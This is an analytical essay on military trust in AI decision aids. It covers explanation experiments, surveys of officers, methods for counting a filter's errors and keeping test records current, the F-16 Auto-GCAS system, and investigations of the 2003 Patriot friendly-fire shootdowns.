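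The experiments give little guidance on this trade-off. The quiz players could confer before giving their final answer, and the triage participants worked from written scenarios. Smith and colleagues want researchers to repeat their work in military exercises and emergency drills, under time pressure and with scarce resources. A tired operator might stop reading explanations and treat their presence as a sign that the system has good reasons. If so, explanations that help in the laboratory could do harm when operators are tired.

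Designers could show explanations for the decisions that would do the most damage if wrong, such as a strike or an order that diverts a brigade's fuel. The staff can identify those decisions without relying on the model. This would be safer than showing explanations only when the system's confidence is low, which could save time but would hide them in cases like the 93 per cent confidence in carbon.

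When a headquarters has fully delegated a decision, nobody reads the explanation as the decision is made. Gor and colleagues tested this kind of delegation in another part of their tournaments. On some questions, an AI system could answer for its team immediately, without anyone's approval. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. The players could protect themselves only by muting the system for the rest of the game.

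An AI system's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. One team muted a system immediately after it answered Willy Wonka, with 90 per cent confidence, to a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, when the correct answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their systems on. Together they achieved 79 per cent of the gain available to someone who knew in advance what every system would answer.

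The teams therefore managed delegation fairly well by watching results, although they had also read the systems' explanations on other questions. However, in 73 per cent of cases they muted a system too late, often after it had lost them points. A quiz team also finds out within seconds that an answer is wrong, whereas a headquarters may find out days later or never.

### Testing whether explanations help

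Researchers already have most of the parts of a better experiment. Kahn and colleagues and Dobos and colleagues varied whether the advice was right, the Israeli experiments added reasons, and the quiz researchers counted both kinds of mistake. Newen and colleagues asked 196 people to rate different models. One model scored 99 per cent on one set of examples and 80 on another, while a steadier one scored 95 and 90. The steadier model deserved more trust because the other might have memorised its examples. If people rate the steadier model higher, that is evidence of calibration, but an army also needs to know whether they would act on the difference.

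An experiment to settle the matter would give officers a realistic task with known answers and randomly assign them to six groups. One group would see only the system's recommendations. Three others would also see either the source data, the influential features or a written rationale. A fifth would see a record of how often the system fails and in what conditions, instead of reasons. The sixth would see a sentence restating the recommendation in different words, to test whether the mere presence of an explanation persuades people.

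The system should be right about nine times in ten, so that officers have a reason to use it. With 480 officers, each group would have 80. If each officer judged 40 recommendations, four of them wrong, each group would make 320 decisions about wrong advice. That would usually be enough to detect a fall from 40 to 30 per cent in how often officers followed wrong advice, as long as each officer's decisions were not too similar to one another. Half of each group should work under time pressure and with a second task.

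The researchers would then report how often each group followed wrong advice and how often it rejected right advice. If people given an explanation followed less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, the explanation would be helping them spot errors. If they followed more advice of both kinds, it would only be persuading them. If the group with the failure record did as well as the groups with explanations, an army could reasonably spend its money on testing before paying for more elaborate displays.

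## What officers say would make them trust AI

The experiments on advice and explanations mostly used cadets and civilians, who don't decide which systems a headquarters adopts. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who might soon make those decisions. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the American armed forces draw their future generals and admirals from these colleges. He asked how far the officers would trust various imaginary AI systems, but not whether they wanted to understand them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that they trusted a system more if it was precise, if people kept some control over it, if few civilians died and if somebody regulated it.

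### How a conjoint survey works

A conjoint survey can show how officers trade off precision, human control and civilian lives. It asks people to judge whole invented systems whose features a computer sets at random. Asking officers whether each feature matters wouldn't reveal these trade-offs, because nearly all would say yes to all three.

Lushenko asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer read about nine systems and rated their trust in each from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The systems varied in nine features: platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. For example, an officer might read about an airborne system that collects intelligence with maximum precision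 and full autonomy, but contributes little to the mission and has no regulator.

Because the computer set each feature independently, systems with maximum precision were no more likely than the others to be lethal or unregulated. Lushenko could therefore compare their average rating with that of systems with moderate precision and attribute the difference to precision. After he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.70 for maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate precision, so maximum precision added 0.11.

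The method gets a lot of data from few people. Lushenko (2024), in a summary that the Brookings Institution republished, reports nearly 100 good responses and more than 800 ratings. He calls the officers a convenience sample that does not represent the American military, or even the Army and Navy. Still, they seem to have taken the task seriously. When he showed them one system both before and after the other nine, their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time.

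### What changed the ratings

One step on the officers' five-point scale equals 0.25 on Lushenko's.

| Change in the invented system | Effect on average trust (scale of 0 to 1) | Steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 | −0.4 |
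| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.2 |

These effects are changes in an average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. Apart from civilian deaths, no factor changed the average rating by as much as half a step.

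Civilian deaths probably mattered most partly because they varied most, from 0–2 to a level that one officer described as 1,000 to 2,000. Precision never fell below "moderate", and it might have mattered just as much if some systems had been wrong nine times in ten. A conjoint survey measures a feature's influence over the range the researcher chose, so the table does not show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about accuracy.

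The officers were also less sceptical than Lushenko's conclusions suggest. He writes that they question the merits of working with AI, and one of them told him, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". But their trust in even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, slightly above the midpoint. Their trust in the systems that caused the most civilian deaths averaged 0.47, just below it.

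Officers preferred systems that shared control with people over fully autonomous or manually operated ones. They especially disliked full autonomy in strikes, a combination that lowered trust by 0.12. Shared control combined with collecting intelligence, relaying communications or protecting troops raised trust by 0.10 or 0.11. Officers might therefore mind less if software ordered fuel by itself, but Lushenko's results don't cover resupply.

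The officers Lushenko surveyed seem to have wanted some regulator but not to have cared much which one, though he emphasises international oversight. Trust averaged 0.67 for systems under international regulation and 0.66 for those under American regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was about 0.58 for systems with no regulation. Lushenko also found that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted it more. He did not vary that opinion at random, so it may not be the cause, and the result met only a loose standard of significance.

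Neither the platform nor which other country used the technology made a clear difference. Some officers said they felt less confident if China had it, since China might also have found ways to counter it, but this did not show up in the averages.

### Explanations were not among the features

None of the nine features concerned understanding or explanation. Lushenko discusses the "black box" problem in his review of earlier research, and says that people who use such systems take a leap of faith. But the officers weren't told whether a system could show its reasons or whether they would be trained in how it worked. A conjoint survey can measure only the effects of features that vary, so this one is not evidence for or against the view that commanders need explanations.

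Precision is the closest of the survey's nine considerations to understanding a system's limits. Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial and 0.70 for maximum, which is at least the right direction for calibrated trust. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. An officer could check that figure against test results without knowing what type of model the system used. In the comments that Lushenko quotes, no officer asks how a system works, but the survey listed nine other considerations and was unlikely to prompt that question.

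The missing features would be easy to add. Some systems could display the source data behind each output, and others could come with a record of their failures. Officers' ratings would then show how much precision they would give up for each feature.

The survey also only loosely matches its stated subject. Lushenko's article is about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the systems he described sound like weapons or drones. His 2024 summary describes the same survey as a study of AI on the battlefield. He argues that the attitudes probably carry over to strategic decisions, because senior officers have to connect tactics with strategy, and he invites anyone who disagrees to rerun the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. A rerun would be useful, because a false-alarm rate that makes sense for a system that spots tanks means very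 little for one that recommends a negotiating position.

### Cadets and British officers

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students as officers. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers had and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, particularly those that contributed a lot to the mission.

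Lushenko does not attribute this to misplaced optimism, and accepting some errors in exchange for a more useful system can be sensible. But the cadets had probably never dealt with the results of a misidentified target. They differed from the senior officers in age, rank and experience, so the comparison cannot show which mattered.

The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, so greater trust reported in a survey does not mean that cadets are easier to mislead.

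Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, examine the common assumption that cadets will readily trust AI in future wars. They discussed their findings with the philosopher Henschke in a podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko said that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust, because the military's leaders keep describing AI as game-changing. He also said that cadets can be trained to trust "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI system commands human soldiers, but he didn't mention any comparison of cadets' trust before and after training, which would be needed to show this.

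Robert Sparrow doubted that older officers should defer to people who grew up with digital technology. He said younger people might have learned from familiarity that the old fears were silly, but they might also have become less critical than they should be. He pointed to airlines, which he thinks have handled automation well because they train people to consider that the instruments may be wrong and to keep up the skills they need to notice when they are.

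Lushenko has tried something similar in his teaching. One group of students planned without AI, another used it to look for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start. He says comparing their experiences showed how much expertise helps people reject bad output, but he gave no figures for this classroom exercise.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Lushenko cites Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) as showing that senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College judge AI by largely the same factors as the Americans he studied. But their study is titled *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, and human augmentation usually means improving people's own abilities with, for example, drugs, implants or powered suits. Officers' views on implants are a poor guide to whether they would trust an AI fuel forecast, so the study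 adds little support to Lushenko's results.

### What the US Air Force has been told about trusting agents

In September 2026 the US Air Force was discussing how to get its people to trust AI agents. The public statements come from people with experience or something to sell, and they do not measure what airmen think or do. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions could increase reliance without increasing trust, since an airman may use an agent only because her unit now allows or expects it.

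Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports remarks on drone defense made at a conference that month by Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus. Hiatt said that trust is crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond to a mass of drones, and that the airman must know a directed-energy weapon, which fires a beam, will stop them cheaply and save scarce interceptors. He expects people to approve the system's actions at first and eventually to start it and step back. He said the challenge is building that trust. He also called the technology "physics fact", which may be true of the beam but doesn't show that the software will pick the right target.

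Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, made a more practical suggestion in July. He thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building trust in uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). This is close to Nathan Wood's argument for familiarity and has the same weakness, because an operator learns only how the aircraft behaves in exercises, which may differ from how it behaves in combat.

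General Luke Cropsey, who has run the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, came closest to saying how much people need to understand. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he favours narrow uses of AI because operators then have a "fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can check them. He links trust to people's ability to relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, a supply officer who knows how much fuel a company normally burns on a long drive can relate the planned drive to the system's fuel estimate, even if she knows nothing about neural networks.

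In a later AFA panel discussion, *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Cropsey set out a bigger ambition of "high trust human machine teams" whose lethality, speed and adaptability grow exponentially. This is hard to combine with the earlier position, because if the teams' speed grows exponentially, operators will soon have no time to check results against their intuition.

"High trust" is also a strange goal for a system that nobody has yet shown to be reliable. Adam Henschke, the third speaker on the podcast, said that trusting something is different from it deserving trust. He warned that trust can be dangerous when it becomes unquestioning, and he wanted armed forces to encourage questions about AI, as they already encourage questions about whether orders are legal and ethical.

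### Why stated trust can differ from reliance

Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the officers in his survey only gave ratings and had no system to use. They also knew how each system had turned out, including how many civilians had died, whereas a commander who lets a fuel order go through doesn't know whether the trucks will arrive. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and sleep loss of a real crisis, and that some of the systems made little sense, such as a communications relay that killed civilians.

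Professional norms probably affected the answers too. Officers learn that they must protect civilians, so few would say they trusted a system that had killed 1,000 of them. But such a system might have worked as its designers intended, which would make it reliable in Lushenko's sense. The largest effect in his survey may therefore reflect what officers approve of more than what they expect to work. Conjoint surveys reduce the temptation to give the respectable answer, because one rating covers nine features at once, but respondents can still read "trust" as "approve".

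The Pentagon also has competing definitions of the word, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. The commentary expects lawyers and compliance officers to base theirs on explainability and human control, and argues that this definition would do more to ensure that someone can be blamed than to help win wars. An officer who has adopted that definition and one who just wants the system to work could give the same rating for different reasons.

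The officers also gave their opinions before most of them could have used current systems at work. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has reached 1.5 million users, and describes a recruiting-style poster in the building that tells staff to use AI. Daily use could have made the officers more trusting or less. Lushenko cites research in which people's trust started high and fell as they saw errors. The number of users doesn't show that they trust the platform, either. An officer who gave every system a 2 in 2023 may now have GenAI.mil summarise her reports each morning because her superiors expect it. If she no longer reads the originals, she relies completely on the summaries, even if she trusts the system no more than she did before.

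## What test records and routine checks can justify

If an officer no longer reads the reports behind the software's morning summary, her trust in the software isn't evidence that the summary is complete. Someone has to count the software's errors. This doesn't require knowing how the model works, so armies can do it even with systems nobody can explain. But the figure a supplier is most likely to quote can hide the most damaging errors, and even a good record covers only the conditions in which it was collected.

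### Counting what a filter misses

Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 reports a day, of which 100 matter. Its AI filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the rest. The staff therefore see 590 reports, of which 95 matter and 495 don't. The filter discards the other 9,410, including five that matter.

A supplier could truthfully call this filter 95 per cent accurate, because it sorts 9,500 of the 10,000 reports correctly. That figure is nearly useless, since a filter that discarded every report would be 99 per cent accurate. If the catch rate dropped to 80 per cent, the filter would miss 20 important reports a day instead of five, but its accuracy would fall only from 95.0 to 94.85 per cent.

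The staff probably wouldn't notice the drop either. They would see 575 reports a day instead of 590, and about 14 in 100 would matter instead of 16. Ordinary day-to-day variation would hide a change that small.

An officer can find missed reports by reading a random sample of the discards. If she reads 200 a day, she will find a missed report about every nine days while the filter works well, and every two to three days after the drop. At 30 seconds a report, this takes an hour and 40 minutes a day.

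Planting reports is faster. If she adds 20 important reports of her own each day, the filter will miss about one a day before the drop and four after it, so one day of planting gives about as much evidence as ten days of reading discards. She must also make sure nobody acts on the fake reports. Planted reports only test for failures she has thought of, so it makes sense to read random discards too, since they may reveal a failure nobody imagined.

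### How much a clean record proves

A system that makes occasional errors will sometimes pass a test by luck. If its true error rate is p and the test cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. The true rate could therefore still plausibly be as high as 3/n after n independent trials without an error, a result known as the rule of three.

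After 300 fuel forecasts with no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be one in 100. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 forecasts without one. If one serious error occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n.

When measuring how often a filter misses important reports, the sample size is the number of important reports in the test, not the total number of reports. If only 60 of the 6,000 reports in a test are important, a filter that catches all 60 could still miss 5 per cent of important reports in use.

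The trials must also be independent. If ten companies drive the same road in the same heat and the system makes 30 forecasts for each, the test has 300 forecasts but perhaps only a handful of independent trials. None of the forecasts would reveal a flaw that appears only in the cold.

### When the time saved is worth the errors

Even a well-tested system makes some errors, so a commander needs a way to decide how many are acceptable. A simple rule is to delegate when the staff time saved per decision is worth more than the added error rate times the harm from an error. The added error rate is how often the system is wrong when nobody checks it, minus how often the final decision is wrong when somebody does.

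Suppose that checking a fuel order takes ten minutes and that checks reduce wrong orders from two in 100 to one in 100. Checking 100 orders then takes 1,000 minutes of staff time, or about 17 hours, and prevents one error, so it is worthwhile only if an error wastes more time than that. An unnecessary truck might waste six hours, so the headquarters should let the software send extra trucks without a check. A company of 100 soldiers that runs out of fuel for half a day loses 1,200 hours, so an officer should check any order that cuts a delivery. The commander can therefore delegate decisions to send more fuel and keep control of decisions to send less.

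A commander can also use the rule to work out how long a test record needs to be. If a system has made no errors in n trials, a cautious commander can use 3/n as the added error rate. If an error would lose 17 hours, 300 orders without an error are enough, but if it would lose 1,200 hours, she would need 21,600, which would take nearly six years at ten orders a day.

Whether the filter is worth using depends heavily on what the staff would do without it. Reading all 10,000 reports would take 83 hours of staff time a day, and the filter saves 78 of them but misses five reports that matter. If the staff would otherwise read everything and miss nothing, the filter would be worth using only if avoiding a miss were worth less than about 16 hours of staff time, and avoiding many misses would be worth more. But few headquarters can spare ten people to read reports all day. A staff with time for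 only 590 reports, picked at random, would see about six of the 100 that matter, while the filter would show them 95. The added error rate is then negative, and the filter is better even if misses do great harm. A headquarters therefore has to measure its own error rate as well as the filter's, and JSP 936 implies the same for route planning.

The rule treats errors as independent, so it underestimates the harm when a whole brigade makes the same mistake at once. It also requires a common unit for time and harm, and staff hours are a poor measure of civilian deaths. A commander could hardly use the rule to decide on a fire mission, and she would still have a legal duty to verify the target.

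A similar calculation can set the filter itself. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, study software that sorts alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. Passing on a false alert wastes an analyst's time, and discarding a real one lets an attack through. The software should therefore pass on an alert if the probability that it is real is greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, instead of the usual 50 per cent.

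On a standard set of network data, one of Chowdhury and Tanvir's two models missed 27,400 attacks at the 50 per cent threshold. With corrected probabilities and the 9 per cent threshold, it missed 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. This is a big improvement if the formula weighs missed attacks against false alarms correctly. But the analysts were simulated, so the results can't support the claim that badly presented confidence figures make people miss more attacks. To represent an analyst who trusted such figures too much, Chowdhury and Tanvir raised the threshold to 70 per cent, and misses rose clearly for only one of the models. The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight, which is wrong once staff run out of time to read them.

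### The F-16 system that pilots came to trust

The US Air Force has already delegated one life-or-death decision to a system that acts without human approval. Air Force F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

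Earlier systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who had passed out. They also gave so many false warnings that some pilots switched them off. A review in 2005–06 found that these crashes were as frequent as before, despite many warning systems.

The engineers therefore had to find out how late an automatic recovery must begin for pilots not to resent it. They had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their limit of comfort, and rate how anxious they had felt. The tests showed that the recovery had to wait until about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. All the errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted manoeuvre had to fit within that margin.

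The designers ranked avoiding collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. Chowdhury and Tanvir assume the reverse order, but the designers' ranking makes sense for a system that pilots can turn off, because it can't prevent collisions while it is off. A headquarters filter has a milder version of the same problem, because staff who get too many useless reports may stop reading them properly.

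Pilots didn't really like the collision avoidance system at first, the Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons said in remarks published by Air University. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about what changed their minds. The main reason was that the system rarely intervened when it shouldn't, and the second was its reliability in tests. The engineers told Niedober and colleagues that they had also distrusted it at first, but that their distrust eased as test data came in.

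The pilots had other reasons besides the record. They liked two arrows on their display that move together as a recovery approaches, and they recognised the manoeuvre from their own training. Both help a pilot predict what the system will do without explaining its algorithm. Interviews with 15 people can't show how much each factor contributed, and test pilots see much more of a system's test results than most officers will.

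The record is strong, but less complete than it looks. One test programme included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 530, by the rule of three. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. That count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths in ground collisions, but Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as what engineers designed it to achieve against past accidents.

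Some individual cases are very convincing. In 2020 two pilots passed out over Nevada in separate incidents, and both came round while the system was pulling up. According to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the Air Force Safety Center said the pilots helped with the recovery but would have acted too late on their own. The US Navy, too, will begin installing the system on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, and Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

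Trust in a headquarters filter is harder to justify than trust in Auto-GCAS. Auto-GCAS uses the physics of flight and a map of ground that doesn't move, and everyone knows within seconds whether it worked. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, advice to commanders published in April 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A fuel forecast is partly based on physics, but whether a report matters depends on what the enemy is trying to do, and a mistake about that may never be discovered.

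A good record can also change how people behave. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect Auto-GCAS to save them will fly more aggressively, or use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go. The test results would then no longer apply, because they came from pilots who flew as they always had. Similarly, patrols might learn which words get a report past the headquarters filter and use them in every report.

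### Where a record stops being a guide

CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well until 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An officer who waits for errors to accumulate will discover such a change late. She can anticipate problems earlier if she knows something about the system's method. For example, if she knows that the fuel model has no input for mud, she can expect its forecasts to be too low when the rains come, though she won't know by how much until somebody measures it.

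Enemy deception is a bigger problem, because the rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, and an enemy can choose cases that don't. The US Army filter described earlier gives priority to surprising events. Suppose it assigns ten bits of surprise to trucks appearing at a river crossing. If the enemy sends empty trucks there every night for a month, the score may fall to one bit. When the trucks then carry an assault force, the filter may discard the report. Its record would have been perfect until then, because all the earlier discards were correct.

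Testers who know that the filter rewards surprise can think of this trick and test it before the enemy uses it. Counting errors would expose the trick only after it had worked. Understanding the method probably helps most against deception, though it would help the enemy just as much if he obtained it.

A software update can make the old test record obsolete. An engineer who knows that only the screen layout changed can keep relying on the record, but if the developers retrained the model, the testers must test it again. They can reduce the work by running both versions on the same 10,000 old reports and reading only those on which the versions disagree, which might be 150. This won't reveal errors that both versions make, and it isn't possible if a company updates the model on its own servers without telling the army.

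Rare events hardly affect a test record. If one report a month concerns a chemical attack, it is one of about 3,000 important reports, and a filter could miss every such report and still catch 95 per cent overall. Someone reading 200 discarded reports a day would probably not discover this for years. But a developer who finds no reports of chemical attacks in the training data knows there is a gap. The headquarters can then test the filter with simulated ones, or add an ordinary rule that sends any report mentioning gas to a human, whatever score the model gives it.

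Confidence figures can be wrong even when the system's overall accuracy is good. To check them, an analyst groups past outputs by the confidence figure the system gave and counts how often the outputs in each group were right. Suppose the filter gave 400 reports a 5 per cent chance of mattering, and 60 of them did. The real chance was 15 per cent, so a filter that discards reports rated below 9 per cent would have wrongly discarded all 400. The analyst can correct this by fitting a curve that converts the stated figures into observed rates, as Chowdhury and Tanvir did.

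Correcting the figures requires past outcomes but no understanding of the method. Interpreting a figure does require knowing the method, because a classifier's score and a percentage in a language model's text come from different processes. The correction also goes out of date when conditions change. Marusich, Files and colleagues add in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that even accurate figures help only if people can use them.

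In each of these cases, understanding the method suggests where the record may no longer apply and what to test next, but it doesn't supply an error rate. A tester working only from theory can list dozens of possible failures without knowing which of them ever happen. The record is also not enough by itself, because a tester may keep trusting it after it no longer applies.

### Keeping the record current

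Testing should start in conditions like those in the field. Probasco and colleagues want testers to try systems in different operating conditions and tell users where the systems work well and where they work badly. Testers of the filter would therefore use reports with spelling mistakes, missing map references and gaps from radio jamming, instead of tidy ones that a contractor wrote.

CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which people may use a system, and to prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions and the acceptable risk change. An order might authorise the filter for the next 30 days in this valley for everything except reports about air defence. Because the order expires, someone has to review the filter's record before renewing the order. CSET also recommends regular certification of units, training for operators, and examinations for those involved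 in lethal operations. A responsible AI officer in each unit would document incidents, as safety officers already do for accidents.

The incident reports will be incomplete, because people can only report the errors they notice. Logs cover the rest if they include the input, the software version, the output, what the officer did and what happened afterwards. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes one way to use them, which is to score each past decision by its result and subtract the total from what the best possible decisions would have scored. The difference measures how much a team lost by following the wrong advice, from a person or a machine, and can be calculated without knowing how the AI works.

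Henrique and Santos also built an algorithm that learns from such data whose opinion to follow in each situation. On data from earlier studies in three domains, it would have raised the teams' scores by 10 to 38 per cent. No team has used it while making decisions, so it is unclear whether people would take its advice. It also needs to be told how past cases turned out, which is known within a day for fuel forecasts but never known for discarded reports unless someone reads them.

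Operators should also practise with a system that fails. Crews of the Patriot air-defence missile trained mainly on routine drills before they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, put people in a simulated self-driving car and found that malfunctions lowered their trust only temporarily. If the car deserved their trust, this finding, the nearest evidence available, should reassure trainers who fear that showing people failures will put them off a useful system. It also suggests that the lesson from one training session may soon fade, so an instructor should cause failures regularly and without warning.

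A headquarters can extend the filter's authority in steps. For the first month, the filter might only mark reports for discarding while the staff work as before, so they can compare its choices with their own. It might then discard only the lowest-scoring half of the reports, and later everything below its threshold. The headquarters relies on the filter more at each step, so it needs a longer record before taking the next one.

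The commander should decide in advance what would make her withdraw that authority. Marusich and colleagues report that people's trust often lags well behind changes in a system's reliability, and that people adjust their trust less as they gain experience with the system. A staff that has used the filter for a year may therefore be especially slow to react when it gets worse.

A fixed trigger avoids relying on impressions. Suppose the headquarters plants 20 important reports a day and restricts the filter whenever it misses four or more. A filter that catches 95 per cent of important reports will set off a false alarm about once every two months. If the catch rate falls to 80 per cent, the trigger will detect the drop on the first day about 59 per cent of the time and within two days about 83 per cent of the time. If the headquarters checks only the 200 random discards, a trigger of four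 misses in ten days will detect the drop about 61 per cent of the time.

A commander can withdraw the filter's authority only if someone can take over its work. Reading everything it discards would take 78 hours a day, and a headquarters that has given its readers other jobs can't supply those hours at short notice. Until the testers find the fault, it could instead lower the filter's threshold and read twice as many reports, which would take about five more hours a day. The commander should know who will work those hours before she lets the filter discard anything.

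## Accident investigations of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems

Patriot and Aegis, two American air-defence systems whose crews have shot down the wrong aircraft, did not use machine learning. Programmers wrote the rules that Patriot, the US Army's missile battery, used to classify objects on its radar. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers, combined radar tracks with labels that the crew entered. The accidents show how people rely on a machine's picture of the sky when they have a few minutes or less to act, but not how well anyone can explain a neural network. Investigators could compare recordings with what the crews had believed. An engineer could have looked up any of the rules, so if a crew didn't know one, it was because nobody had taught it to them.

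### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado as it began its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. Their system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

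Programmers had based the criteria for that symbol on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The criteria were therefore very broad, and a Tornado descending with a silent transponder met them. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could also have checked a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

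The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Army's study of the human errors behind the shootings, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since the system classified it. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board was reconstructing this event from witness statements and recorded data, while Hawley mentions his in passing. In a minute the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery about the track, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the system's classification. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the board expected the system to reclassify it as its flight path changed.

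After this shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile but found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

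The director either did not know that a ready launcher would fire by itself or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board's judgment was hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

### The faults that nobody taught

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only about one per 20,500 sorties but 18 per cent of the American batteries' 11 engagements.

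Friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that a silent transponder was also weak evidence of an enemy. If transponders had failed on only one sortie in 100, 410 friendly flights would have been silent, compared with nine missiles. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Army therefore had good reason to warn crews that a friendly aircraft might not answer.

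The board also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would make sense against a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, but admitted that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes of the incidents.

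Hawley traces the problem back much further. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully solve this, and operators' training and procedures never covered it. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but never tested whether they could. Quoting the official inquiries, Hawley describes the Army's culture as one of "trusting the system without question".

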